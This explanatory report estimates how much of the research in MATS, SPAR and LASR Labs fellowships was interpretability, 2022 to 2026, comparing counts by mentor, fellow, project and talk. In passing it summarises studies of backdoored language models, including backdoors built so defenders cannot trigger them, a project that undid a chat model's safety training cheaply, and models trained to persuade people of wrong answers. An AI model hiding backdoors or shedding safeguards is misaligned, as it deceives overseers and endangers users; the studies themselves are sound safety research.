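# How much of MATS, SPAR, LASR and similar AI safety fellowships has been interpretability research, 2022 to 2026

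## The programs, the meaning of interpretability, and the ways to count a share

An AI safety fellowship is a research program, usually a few months long, in which people early in their careers carry out a project under an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The fellowships are large relative to this small field. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, compares MATS's intake of about 60 people with some 500 technical researchers in the whole field. They wrote that a program of that size might unintentionally steer the field if it supported too many mentors with one style of research. They also planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance".

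Interpretability is the branch of AI safety that tries to explain what a model does by examining its inner workings. Its share of the fellowships' research between 2022 and 2026 depends a good deal on what one counts and how broadly one defines interpretability.

### How a fellowship runs

MATS, which operates in Berkeley and London, has the fullest public record. Its initials once stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. For years the program called its fellows "scholars". MATS (2026) told prospective applicants that it had supported more than 500 fellows with over 100 mentors between late 2021 and January 2026. It names each run of the program, or cohort, by season and year and also numbers it, so Summer 2025 is also MATS 8.0.

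MATS chooses mentors before allocating places for fellows. Prospective mentors fill in a form, and in 2023 the program's executives then judged how much each research agenda might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and what the field might learn from trying it. MATS added an independent advisory board for the Winter 2025 cohort. Money was short in 2023, so the executives gave each place to the mentor with whom they expected one more fellow to do the most good. An experienced mentor could receive four places before a new mentor received one.

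Fellows were selected only after that, and mentors largely set their own tests. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in his field and show him how far they got. Today applicants apply first to a track, which is a broad research area, and then to streams within it, each made up of a mentor or team of mentors and their fellows. Streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching process produces a single offer. Under both procedures, what a cohort works on depends mostly on which mentors are chosen and how places are divided among them.

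Some mentors run a training phase before the research phase and keep only some of the trainees. For winter 2023-24, Nanda trained 30 people remotely for a month and kept 10. The research phase lasted eight to ten weeks at that time and now lasts twelve. Fellows write a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a closing symposium, formerly in ten-minute talks and more recently on posters. They can then apply for an extension of six to twelve months, and about three-quarters of them enter it.

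Kairos, a field-building organization, runs the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote. Mentors post three-month projects, and applicants choose among them. Most projects take 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026.

LASR Labs, short for London AI Safety Research, runs a full-time, 13-week program in London in which each team of three or four fellows writes one paper under a supervisor. Fellows spend the first week weighing candidate projects and stating their preferences, and staff then match them into teams.

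### What counts as interpretability

A neural network's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Interpretability researchers examine weights and activations, rather than only inputs and outputs, to find structure that explains the network's behaviour.

The papers that MATS lists for its Summer 2024 cohort include a study of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse and often cannot undo a bad push. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, one of them a MATS fellow, looked inside the network and found a plan that could not be seen by watching the game alone, a representation that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. They describe the plan as causal, meaning that it helps to produce the moves. The plan grew longer and better over the first few steps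 of a level. The network also paced in circles at the start, which gave it extra computation before it committed itself.

Few projects are so easy to classify. A narrow count includes only projects in mechanistic interpretability, such as the Sokoban study. These projects explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. They describe these computations in terms of circuits (groups of components that together carry out some step) or learned features (patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable).

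A broad count includes any project whose main method reads or edits a model's activations or weights to explain or detect what the model is doing. Probes are small classifiers that read a piece of information from the activations, so work with them counts even if nobody explains how the model uses that information. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does not count. It also changes the weights, but including it would classify nearly every project that trains a model as interpretability.

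A labelled count is the number of projects that the program itself filed under interpretability, whatever their methods. It requires an interpretability label, which programs no longer always have. None of MATS's seven current tracks has interpretability in its name, and MATS puts mechanistic interpretability theory in its theory track.

Other papers on the Summer 2024 list require judgement to classify. Sara Price and colleagues trained language models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that switch on when a model meets headlines from after its training data ends. Their probes distinguished past from future events with 90 percent accuracy, but much of the work was prompting and training. The study does not meet the narrow definition of interpretability, and it meets the broad one only if the probes were the main method. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also used probing, but only as a side test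 in an experiment on whether training with human feedback makes models better at persuading people of wrong answers. That study is not interpretability under either definition. Andis Draguns and colleagues built backdoors from what they call cryptographic transformer circuits. A keyword search for "circuits" would find the paper, but its purpose is close to the opposite of interpretability, because they designed the model's internals so that a defender with full access could not trigger the hidden behaviour.

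Research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, is even harder to classify. MATS chose a project on tools for monitoring and understanding chains of thought as one of the spotlight talks at its ninth cohort's symposium. A project on this subject that uses only the written text falls outside the narrow count, because it explains the answer through sentences rather than through the model's computation. It also falls outside the broad count, because it neither reads nor edits activations or weights. It belongs in the labelled count if the program filed it under interpretability, which the program might well do, since the project aims to understand why the model answered as it did and the mentor may be an interpretability researcher. The argument against calling it interpretability is that the text is an output like any other, and a model's written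 reasons may not match the process that produced its answer. Such projects, if labelled interpretability, would add only to the labelled count, so a program's labelled share could hold steady while its fellows moved from studying activations to studying text.

In a comment on the winter retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, one mentor pointed out that MATS's interpretability heading for the following cohort included people who did not work on interpretability "in any narrow sense", the mentor among them. The mentor added that everyone under the heading at least worked with model internals.

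### The share as a formula

Once every unit has a yes or a no, the share is a fraction. Give each unit a weight w and a mark x, which is 1 if the unit counts as interpretability and 0 if it does not. Then

share = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

or, in words, the sum of the weights of the interpretability units divided by the sum of all the weights. With equal weights this is a plain proportion. The unit can be a mentor, a fellow, a project or a talk, and the choice can change the result a great deal.

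A hypothetical cohort has 4 mentors and 10 fellows. Mentor A works on interpretability and has 5 fellows, who run 3 projects. Mentor B has 2 fellows with a project each, C has 2 fellows on a joint project, and D has 1 fellow with 1 project. At the symposium, all of A's projects get a talk. One of B's fellows is ill and D's fellow is abroad, so neither presents.

| Unit | A (interpretability) | B | C | D | Total | Interpretability share |
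|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Fellows | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| Projects | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 43% |
| Talks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 60% |

Every figure in the last column is correct. The fellow share is double the mentor share because A has twice the average number of fellows. When each fellow has one mentor, the fellow share equals the mentor share multiplied by the ratio of fellows per interpretability mentor to fellows per mentor overall, which here is 25 percent × (5 / 2.5) = 50 percent. A list of mentors alone is not enough to calculate that ratio.

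The number of fellows per mentor can vary this much in real cohorts. Another mentor who commented under the winter retrospective had taken ten fellows that season, far more than most. The mentor argued that the number of fellows is a much more important measure of MATS's resources than the number of mentors, but conceded that the number of fellows is harder to establish from outside.

Fellows can also be weighted by time, since one who stays for an extension does more research than one who leaves after twelve weeks. If three-quarters of fellows stay for 26 more weeks, the average fellow spends 12 weeks in the research phase and 19.5 in the extension, so the extension makes up 62 percent of the total; MATS puts it at about 60 percent. Suppose that in the invented cohort 4 of A's 5 fellows stay for the 26 extra weeks and 2 of the other 5 do. A's stream then accounts for 164 of 276 fellow-weeks,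 and the interpretability share weighted by time is 59 percent.

Including the training phase can distort a count further. If mentor A trained 15 people to select those 5, and no other mentor ran a training phase, a count of everyone who started gives 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. It is better to count people in the research phase, because trainees who drop out before it never do the full project.

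### Multiple labelling and the errors of a complete count

Programs sometimes file one project under several categories. Rocket, Gil and colleagues note in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that they did this with some of the symposium projects. Mentors can also have more than one label. For example, the MATS mentor page *Lee Sharkey* has the tags Interpretability and Technical AI Governance.

Suppose that 2 of A's 3 projects are also labelled "evaluations", the field's word for tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The cohort then has 7 projects and 9 labels. Interpretability appears on 3 of the 7 projects (43 percent) and makes up 3 of the 9 labels (33 percent). If each project with two labels counts half toward each category, interpretability has 2 of the 7 projects, or 29 percent. "Share of projects" most naturally means the 43 percent figure, but category shares counted that way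 add up to 129 percent, so subtracting interpretability's share from 100 does not give the combined share of the other categories.

None of this is sampling error, which is the slight variation a pollster would see between one sample of 1,000 voters and another. A count of every fellow in a cohort has no margin of error for that variation, because it leaves no one out. A complete count can still be wrong, for two reasons.

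One source of error is labelling. These mistakes seldom cancel out, because a counter who misjudges a mentor's field tends to mislabel the mentor's whole stream. In a cohort of 60, reclassifying one stream of ten fellows changes interpretability's share of fellows by about 17 percentage points.

The other problem is missing records. Say an outsider knows that the invented cohort ran 7 projects but can find only the 5 that reached the symposium, 3 of them interpretability. The project share then lies between 3/7 and 5/7 (43 to 71 percent), and only information about the missing two will narrow the range. This kind of gap occurred in summer 2023, when some fellows' work did not appear at the symposium. The denominator can also be uncertain, as in the winter retrospective, which lists 20 mentors in one passage and 23 in another.

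### What each kind of record can show

The retrospectives for summer 2023 and winter 2023-24, which MATS staff wrote using the program's own data, are the most detailed sources. They cover the numbers of fellows and mentors, the subjects of the symposium talks and the reasons for planned changes. But their breakdowns by subject give only the total number of symposium projects or talks in each category, so an outsider who defines interpretability differently cannot reclassify individual projects.

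Programs usually publish a mentor list before the cohort starts, and anyone can look up what each mentor works on. But the list does not show how many fellows each mentor took, so counting names gives every mentor equal weight, including one in summer 2023 who took no fellows because no applicant met the required standard. A mentor's field also does not determine what the fellows work on. About a quarter of fellows that summer told Rocket and colleagues that they had total creative control over their research direction, and a few switched streams. The list is also sometimes missing, as on MATS's Summer 2024 page, which has "Coming soon" where the streams should be.

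Project catalogues are the best source for an independent count because a reader can apply the narrow and broad definitions to each project. The MATS catalogue for Summer 2025 is especially useful because every fellow contributed to the poster session (MATS, 2025). But the method is often unclear from a project's title, and a poster by four fellows counts the same as a poster by one unless the counter weights posters by the number of fellows named. SPAR's lists describe projects before anyone has joined them, so they show what mentors proposed rather than what fellows ended up doing. Counting by project or by fellow makes less difference at LASR Labs, where each team has three or four fellows and the two shares must therefore be close.

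Lists of published papers are a poorer substitute because they leave out unpublished research and don't make clear who did the work. One paper on the Summer 2024 list, a benchmark of AI research engineering, has 23 authors, and MATS credits one of them as its own.

Staff comments are another source. Replying to a reader under the winter retrospective, MATS staff gave a breakdown of fellows by research area that the retrospective itself does not contain. Most outsiders lack a count by fellow, and the staff could see the full list. But they gave no definitions or names, so nobody outside can check the breakdown. In the same thread they gave the percentages they planned for the next cohort, which the actual cohort may not have matched. The vaguest records give only a direction of change. On its Winter 2025 page, for example, MATS reports that it reduced the proportion of interpretability research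 but gives no figure.

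## MATS from 2022 to summer 2023

The mentor lists for the 2022 MATS cohorts include few interpretability researchers. These lists are the best evidence of how much interpretability the program supported that year. The earliest published figure for the research itself is from summer 2023, when about one-fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability.

### The mentor lists of 2022

MATS began as a program in alignment theory, which is conceptual and mathematical work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a trial in late 2021 with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger. According to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (ozhang, evhub and Victor W, 2021), each participant finished by rewriting and extending an existing piece of research that Hubinger had picked. With one mentor, the share of mentors working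 on interpretability can only be 0 or 100 percent, so summer 2022 is a more useful starting point.

SERI announced six mentors for that summer in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022): Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. None of them was known mainly for interpretability by then, so the narrow and broad counts are both 0 of 6. However, the announcement doesn't give the mentors' research fields, and misclassifying one mentor would change the share by 17 percentage points.

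The final line-up was slightly different. MATS gives totals of 31 fellows and 7 mentors but doesn't name the seventh mentor. If that person worked on interpretability, the share was 1 in 7 mentors, or 14 percent. It may have been Neel Nanda, who co-wrote one of the two papers that MATS lists for the cohort, but he could have started working with the fellow on that paper later. MATS does not give the number of fellows per mentor, so only the share of mentors can be calculated.

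The paper Nanda co-wrote is clearly mechanistic interpretability. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group, worked out an algorithm that could do this, and used the networks' weights to show that they had learned it. The other paper is about odd tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads) that make GPT models fail, and its one-line description does not give the method. At least one of the cohort's two listed papers was therefore interpretability, although possibly none of the cohort's mentors specialised in it.

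Six research posts that link back to *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* cover a mix of topics closer to the mentor list's. Four appeared on 18 July 2022, three days after the program's two-week research sprint was due to end, and their titles mention deception, training goals and conditioning generative models. Only one of the six, a November post on "auditing games", has interpretability in its title. The links don't prove that fellows wrote all six posts, though one title includes the words "for SERI MATS".

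*SERI MATS Program* (2022) lists 17 mentors for winter 2022-23. Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and Armstrong had been on the summer list. The other 13 were Neel Nanda, Alex Turner, Dan Hendrycks, Andrew Critch, Jesse Clifton, Owain Evans, Nate Soares, Quintin Pope, Richard Ngo, Rebecca Gorman, Vanessa Kosoy, Vivek Hebbar and Victoria Krakovna. Only Nanda clearly belongs in the narrow count, which gives 1 of 17, or 6 percent. MATS lists eight papers for the cohort. In one of them, Nanda, Wes Gurnee and others used probes on seven language models and found single neurons that respond to particular features of a text.

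Turner, who co-wrote three of the eight papers, is harder to classify. In one, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that finds its way through mazes, identified eleven channels inside it that track the location of the goal, and partly redirected the network by changing them. The other two are about steering. In the simplest version, the researchers subtract a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and add the difference back while the model is writing, which makes the output more positive. Steering edits activations mainly to control a model rather than to explain it, so on a strict reading it falls outside even the broad count. The maze study is enough to include Turner, which brings the broad count to 2 of 17, or 12 percent.

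The announced list may also be missing an interpretability researcher, Lee Sharkey. Rocket and colleagues include him among the mentors who returned in summer 2023 from the previous winter, but SERI had not announced him for that winter. MATS still gives a total of 17 winter mentors. If Sharkey replaced someone outside interpretability, the narrow count rises to 2 of 17 (12 percent) and the broad count to 3 of 17 (18 percent). If he was an eighteenth mentor not included in the total, the shares are 11 and 17 percent.

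The cohort had 58 fellows, an average of 3.4 per mentor, but again there is no breakdown by stream, so the share of fellows doing interpretability could have been far from the share of mentors. If Nanda had taken ten fellows that winter, as he did a year later, his stream alone would have held 17 percent of the cohort. SERI also let people apply with their own research proposal instead of to a mentor, and the mentor share doesn't count anyone who got in that way.

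Interpretability's share looks much larger when measured by papers. Two of the eight listed papers (25 percent), the neuron study and the maze study, meet the narrow definition, and adding the two steering papers would make it half. But a list this short mostly shows which streams published, and Turner co-authored three of those four papers.

### Summer 2023: mentors and fellows

Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 had also mentored the previous winter: Turner, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Wentworth, Sharkey, Clifton, Nanda, Evans, Krakovna and Hebbar. The five new ones were Ethan Perez, Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, Jeffrey Ladish and Claudia Shi. MATS had advertised Daniel Kokotajlo instead of Shi, but this doesn't change either count.

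The narrow count is 2 of 15, Nanda and Sharkey. Adding Turner makes the broad count 3, and Hendrycks could make it 4. Hendrycks is an author of three papers that MATS lists from the cohort. One tests whether models follow simple rules, and another is mainly a set of 3,668 questions that measure hazardous knowledge. The third, by Andy Zou and colleagues, introduces representation engineering, which reads and manipulates patterns spread across many neurons to monitor traits such as honesty. Zou and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from work on neurons and circuits, so it belongs only in the broad count.

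| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Narrow mentor share | Broad mentor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7, of whom 6 named | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Winter 2022-23, as announced | 58 | 17 | 1 of 17 (6%): Nanda | 2 of 17 (12%): Nanda, Turner |
| Winter 2022-23, if Sharkey replaced another mentor | 58 | 17 | 2 of 17 (12%): Nanda, Sharkey | 3 of 17 (18%): Nanda, Sharkey, Turner |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 2 of 15 (13%): Nanda, Sharkey | 3 or 4 of 15 (20 or 27%): Nanda, Sharkey, Turner, perhaps Hendrycks |

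The share of mentors working on interpretability seems to have risen over the three cohorts, but the numbers are very small. Between winter and summer 2023, the narrow share may have risen only from 12 to 13 percent, and that rise would be due to a fall in the total number of mentors.

The summer 2023 papers also give a minimum for the share of fellows who worked on interpretability. MATS credits 26 fellows on 18 papers. Six are mechanistic interpretability papers, and nine fellows worked on them, eight with Nanda and one with Sharkey. In one of the six, Callum McDougall and colleagues studied an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, in the small language model GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head suppresses that prediction. This suppression accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect.

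At least 9 of the 60 fellows, or 15 percent, therefore did mechanistic interpretability. With the two fellows on the representation engineering paper, at least 11, or 18 percent, did interpretability in the broad sense. The true shares could be much higher, since 34 fellows have no paper on the list. These minimums also assume that MATS listed each paper under the right cohort. It probably did for most papers, but Meg Tong appears on the pages for both winter 2022-23 and summer 2023, so some work may have run across cohorts.

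If all eight fellows who published with Nanda were in his stream, he supervised at least 13 percent of the cohort while making up 7 percent of its mentors. The mentor shares for 2022 could also understate interpretability if its mentors took more fellows than average.

Interpretability's share would look larger still if the training phase were counted. Of the 69 people who started, 60 went on to the research phase, and most of those who left had trained under two mentors. Rocket and colleagues don't name the two, but they illustrate the process with a testimonial from someone who had gone through Nanda's training the previous winter and not been selected. If all nine who left were training in interpretability, 18 of the 69 would be known to have worked on it, or 26 percent, compared with 15 percent in the research phase.

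### The one-fifth figure

According to Rocket and colleagues, a fifth of final projects "involved mechanistic interpretability" and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations. A demonstration shows that a model can do something dangerous or that a safeguard fails. For example, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. They used ordinary fine-tuning, so neither count of interpretability includes their project.

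On these figures, mechanistic interpretability was not the largest category that summer, but it had more than an even share. The cohort worked across 12 research areas, so an equal split would have given each about 8 percent. Both fractions are approximate, according to MATS's page for the cohort.

Rocket and colleagues attached two cautions to their breakdown of symposium projects. One is that some fellows' work did not appear at the symposium. Suppose that a fraction f of the cohort's projects did appear, and that exactly a fifth of those were mechanistic interpretability. The share for the whole cohort then lies between

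0.2f and 0.2f + (1 − f).

The lower limit is the share if none of the missing projects were mechanistic interpretability, and the upper limit is the share if all of them were. If a tenth of the projects are missing, the range is 18 to 28 percent. The share could rise much more than it could fall because most projects at the symposium were on other subjects. For it to fall to 15 percent, a quarter of all projects would have to be missing, and none of those could be mechanistic interpretability. A gap that large seems unlikely, since the symposium talk was one of the two milestones on which the program graded fellows. If the missing projects had the same mix of subjects as those at the symposium, the share would still be a fifth.

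Some projects also fell under several categories. "Involved" most naturally means that a fifth of projects had the mechanistic interpretability label, whatever other labels they had. On that reading the figure is correct as a share of projects, but it fully counts projects that were only partly interpretability. If half of the projects with that label had one other label and counted half toward each category, the share would drop to 15 percent, or to 10 percent if all of them did.

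The fraction could also be a share of labels, though the wording makes this less likely. The share of projects would then be higher, at one fifth times the average number of labels per project.

| Assumption | Share of projects on mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| As published | 20% |
| A tenth of projects missing, none on mechanistic interpretability | 18% |
| A tenth of projects missing, all on mechanistic interpretability | 28% |
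| Half of the mechanistic interpretability projects have a second label, with credit split equally | 15% |
| The published fraction is a share of labels, with 1.25 labels per project | 25% |

The best single estimate is still that 20 percent of the cohort's projects were on mechanistic interpretability. The share is roughly 15 to 28 percent under the milder of these assumptions, and it is not a majority under any of the assumptions.

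The one-fifth figure is a narrow count, because MATS's summary of the cohort mentions activation engineering, which includes steering, separately from mechanistic interpretability. It would also leave out representation engineering if MATS used the category names in their usual sense. The broad share was therefore probably above a fifth, but the published fractions do not show by how much. Comparing the one-fifth figure with a broad count from a later cohort would suggest a rise even if the research had not changed. The 37 percent narrow figure for winter 2023-24 is a fairer comparison.

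The list of papers is also a poor guide to the broad share. Six of the 18 papers (33 percent) meet the narrow definition, compared with 20 percent of projects. Either the interpretability fellows published more per project or MATS recorded their papers more fully. If the same ratio held in winter 2022-23, the 25 percent of papers that met the narrow definition then would correspond to about 15 percent of projects. That is close to the mentor share of 6 to 12 percent, but eight papers are too few for the match to mean much.

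### Was the cohort too concentrated?

Commenters on the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues argued about the two fractions. One took them as a sign that MATS was "Goodharting", or pursuing what is easy to measure at the expense of the real goal. This commenter worried that projects with quick feedback and legible results were crowding out more speculative and neglected research.

MATS disagreed, saying that it was mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, meaning research on AI systems built with roughly today's methods, and that most of its projects should therefore be of that kind. It thought projects that often "touch reality" tend to offer the highest expected reduction in catastrophic risk. It also supported speculative agendas, partly as a hedge and partly because one of them might change how the field thinks. Its examples of these from that summer included agent foundations (the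 mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), cooperation among several AI systems, and activation engineering. It added that funders' preferences partly shaped its choice of mentors and that it was looking for more varied funding.

Another commenter did not find a third for evaluations and demonstrations and a fifth for mechanistic interpretability especially high, and asked what the shares would be without Goodharting. The critic was unsure but suggested half as much or even less, particularly for evaluations and demonstrations. That would put mechanistic interpretability at 10 percent or below. In a further comment, someone asked whether an ideal portfolio would really give more than half of its projects to the two categories combined.

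Projects could have more than one label, so it is unclear whether mechanistic interpretability and evaluations or demonstrations together made up more than half. Their combined share was between 33 percent, if every mechanistic interpretability project was also an evaluation or demonstration, and 53 percent, if no project had both labels. The critic complained more about evaluations than about interpretability, so the complaint is weak evidence that people at the time thought interpretability dominated MATS.

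MATS also pointed out that, despite a broad call for mentors, it had turned down only about two people who expressed interest. Different selection decisions could therefore have changed little. Accepting two more mentors from outside interpretability would have lowered the narrow mentor share from 13 percent to 12. MATS had more control over the number of fellows in each stream, up to the limit the mentor had set.

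## MATS in winter 2023-24, one cohort with four different figures

About 44 percent of MATS fellows worked on interpretability in winter 2023-24. Three other figures for the same cohort range from 35 to 52 percent. All four can be correct, because some are shares of fellows and others are shares of talks or mentors, and they are not all based on the same definition of interpretability.

### Where the figures come from

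Two of the figures come from the retrospective MATS published in May 2024. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 52 percent of the talks at the closing symposium featured interpretability and 37 percent featured mechanistic interpretability. They sorted the talks twice, once by research agenda and once into broader categories.

The 44 percent figure comes from Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the retrospective and is now one of MATS's two executive directors. A commenter had noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top in a survey of where fellows wanted to work. Kidd replied that most fellows were working on agendas for which such companies had world-leading teams, and he supported this with the share in each area. Interpretability was followed by evaluations and demonstrations (18 percent), then oversight and control (17 percent). Oversight is research on supervising AI systems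 whose work people cannot easily check, and control is research on limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried to cause it. Agent foundations had 8 percent, and formal verification, which seeks mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, had 3 percent.

A mentor in the same comment thread estimated that about 8 of the cohort's 23 mentors did mechanistic interpretability, or 35 percent.

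| Share | What it counts | Kind of interpretability | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Talks | Any | Rocket and colleagues |
| 44% | Fellows | Any | Ryan Kidd, in a comment |
| 37% | Talks | Mechanistic | Rocket and colleagues |
| 35% | Mentors | Mechanistic | A mentor, in a comment |

### How all four can be true

The 52 percent of talks that featured interpretability includes the 37 percent that featured mechanistic interpretability. The other 15 percent featured other kinds of interpretability. For example, one of the cohort's ten research agendas was concept-based interpretability, which explains a model in terms of concepts that people already use.

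Kidd's 44 percent is for interpretability in general, so the comparable figure for talks is 52 percent. The 8-point gap could be because fellows outside interpretability presented in larger teams, which would mean fewer talks per person. Some talks may also have featured interpretability although Kidd counted the speakers under another area.

The way the two talk percentages were rounded helps to separate these explanations. (The calculations here and below use the published figures, but MATS did not publish the results.) There were 63 fellows, so if none gave more than one talk, there were at most 63 talks. The only totals up to 63 that can give both 52 and 37 percent after rounding are 27, 46, 52, 54, 60, 62 and 63. A total of 27 seems too low, because MATS had just lengthened the symposium from one day to two so that nobody had to choose between simultaneous talks. The table shows what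 three of the other totals would imply if every fellow took part in exactly one talk and 28 fellows worked on interpretability.

| Talks in total | Interpretability talks | Other talks | Fellows per interpretability talk | Fellows per other talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 24 | 22 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 54 | 28 | 26 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 63 | 33 | 30 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If there were 46 or 54 talks, team size alone could explain the gap. Some teams outside interpretability were meant to have more than one fellow, since the mentors from New York University's Alignment Research Group told applicants that each project would have a small team. If there were 60 or more talks, interpretability would have had more talks than fellows, so some of its speakers must have come from other areas.

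Neel Nanda's ten fellows were continuing projects they had begun in pairs, so they probably gave about five talks between them. If there were 46 talks in total, the other 18 interpretability fellows would have had to give 19 for interpretability to make up 52 percent. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right, and the 52 percent probably includes a few talks by people whose main subject was something else.

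There were probably few of these. Rocket and colleagues say that interpretability took up the whole first day of the two-day symposium, which is consistent with a share of about half. The organisers must have thought most of those talks were mainly about interpretability, or they would have put them on the second day.

### Twenty mentors or 23?

The retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in its introduction and 23 in its section on the mentors. The eight who did mechanistic interpretability are 35 percent of 23. If the total is 20, the share is 40 percent if it includes all eight, but 25 percent (5 of 20) if the three mentors left out were among them.

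The higher total, 23 mentors, is more reliable because Rocket and colleagues name them all. Seven had mentored for MATS before and 16 were new. MATS's own page on the cohort, *Winter 2024*, also gives 16 new mentors but a total of 20, which would mean only four had returned.

The lower total may have come from a survey. According to the retrospective, 95 percent of mentors would have made less progress on their own projects if they had taken another fellow, and 20 percent would have had less time for their other fellows. Those percentages match 19 and 4 out of 20 mentors, but no whole number out of 23 gives either one.

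The estimate of eight is less certain than the total, because the mentor who made it wrote "~8" and gave no names for that winter. Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Adrià Garriga-Alonso are the three of the 23 who clearly belong in a narrow count. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who study how structure forms inside a network during training, are reasonable additions. So is Jessica Rumbelow, who asked applicants how they would find out what a model had learned from its training data, which brings the count to six. One way to reach eight is to add Alex Turner and Andy Zou, though their work on steering and representation engineering fits the broad definition better than the narrow one.

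If those were the eight, 3 to 6 of the 23 mentors (13 to 26 percent) would count as interpretability mentors under the narrow standard applied to the 2022 and 2023 lists. The 35 percent would then be closer to a broad share, and comparing it with the narrow share of 13 percent for summer 2023 would exaggerate the rise.

### The effect of one large stream

Kidd's 44 percent comes to about 28 of the 63 fellows. Ten of the 28 were in Nanda's stream. Without that stream, 18 of 53 fellows worked on interpretability, or 34 percent.

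Leaving out Nanda's stream shows how much a single stream could change the share. By comparison, removing an interpretability stream of three fellows would lower it only from 44 to 42 percent. The share without Nanda's stream is no more accurate, since his fellows did as much research as anyone else's.

Nanda's stream also explains most of the gap between the mentor share and the fellow share. If the eight mentors supervised all 28 interpretability fellows, they averaged 3.5 fellows each, while the other 15 mentors averaged 2.3. Without Nanda, the remaining seven averaged 2.6, slightly more than mentors in other fields. Those seven were 32 percent of the remaining 22 mentors, close to the 34 percent of fellows. The comparison is rough because the eight were supposed to be mechanistic interpretability mentors and Kidd's category was wider.

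### The effect of counting trainees

Twenty of Nanda's 30 trainees did not reach the research phase. If they count as part of the cohort, 48 of its 83 members, or 58 percent, worked on interpretability. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing from the start that they could not continue. Including them too raises the share to 64 percent.

| People counted | Interpretability | Total | Share |
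|---|---|---|---|
| Research phase | 28 | 63 | 44% |
| Research phase without Nanda's stream | 18 | 53 | 34% |
| Research phase and the 20 other trainees | 48 | 83 | 58% |
| Research phase, the 20 other trainees and the 14 auditors | 62 | 97 | 64% |

The number of auditors is doubtful. Thirty trainees and 14 auditors add up to 44 people, but Rocket and colleagues also say that 24 trainees received a stipend and 15 others took part without one, which makes 39. If 39 people were in the training phase, the last share in the table would be 62 percent.

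In the 58 percent figure, a trainee who left after five weeks also counts as much as a fellow who stayed for the whole ten-week research phase. Nanda's trainees spent the first three weeks on lectures, reading groups, pair programming and sessions in which they watched him do research, then two weeks on a research sprint. Weighting people by time gives 430 of 780 person-weeks, or 55 percent, if all five weeks of training are included for all 30 trainees, and 340 of 690, or 49 percent, if only the two-week sprint is included.

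No other stream had a training phase that winter, so every trainee was studying mechanistic interpretability. MATS had previously put incoming fellows through a general alignment course, but replaced it with weekly discussions during the research phase.

### Why the fellow share is the best answer

Kidd's 44 percent is the most direct measure of how much of the cohort worked on interpretability, because it gives every fellow equal weight, unlike the counts of talks and mentors. It appears to leave out trainees who never began a full project, since Kidd was describing the fellows who had finished the program.

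He seems to have given each fellow one main area. His percentages add up to 90, which leaves 10 percent for smaller areas such as cooperative AI. If he had counted many fellows under two headings, the total would probably have been above 100.

The figure is still approximate. Kidd gave 18 percent for evaluations and demonstrations, which does not match a whole number of the 63 fellows, since 11 rounds to 17 percent and 12 to 19 percent. He may have divided some fellows between areas or used a slightly different total. Either would probably change the number of interpretability fellows by only one or two.

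A larger error could arise if Kidd classified fellows by their mentor's field. He gave the planned shares for the next cohort in the same form, and those could only have come from mentors and places because the fellows had not started. Garriga-Alonso, for example, is an author of three mechanistic interpretability papers on MATS's list for the winter cohort, if one includes a set of small networks with known circuits for testing other researchers' methods. He también wrote a fourth paper, with the fellows Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, on what happens when the reward used to train a language model contains occasional very large errors. That paper is not interpretability, but a count by mentor would still put both fellows under interpretability.

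Turner's stream raises the same problem. MATS credits four fellows on the stream's paper about gradient routing, which confines particular capabilities to chosen parts of a network. This makes the network's internals easier to understand, but gradient routing is mainly a training method, so it falls outside the narrow definition and probably outside the broad one. If Kidd counted those four as interpretability fellows, a stricter count would give 24 of 63, or 38 percent.

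Nine of the 19 papers that MATS lists for the cohort (47 percent) are on mechanistic interpretability, which offers a rough check on the cohort's figures. In one, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Nanda replaced parts of a language model with wider layers in which only a few units are active at a time, which made it easier to trace how the model reaches an answer. In another, Niels uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits on the inputs where each circuit differed most from the full model. Two of the three circuits failed even on ordinary inputs from the task they were supposed to explain.

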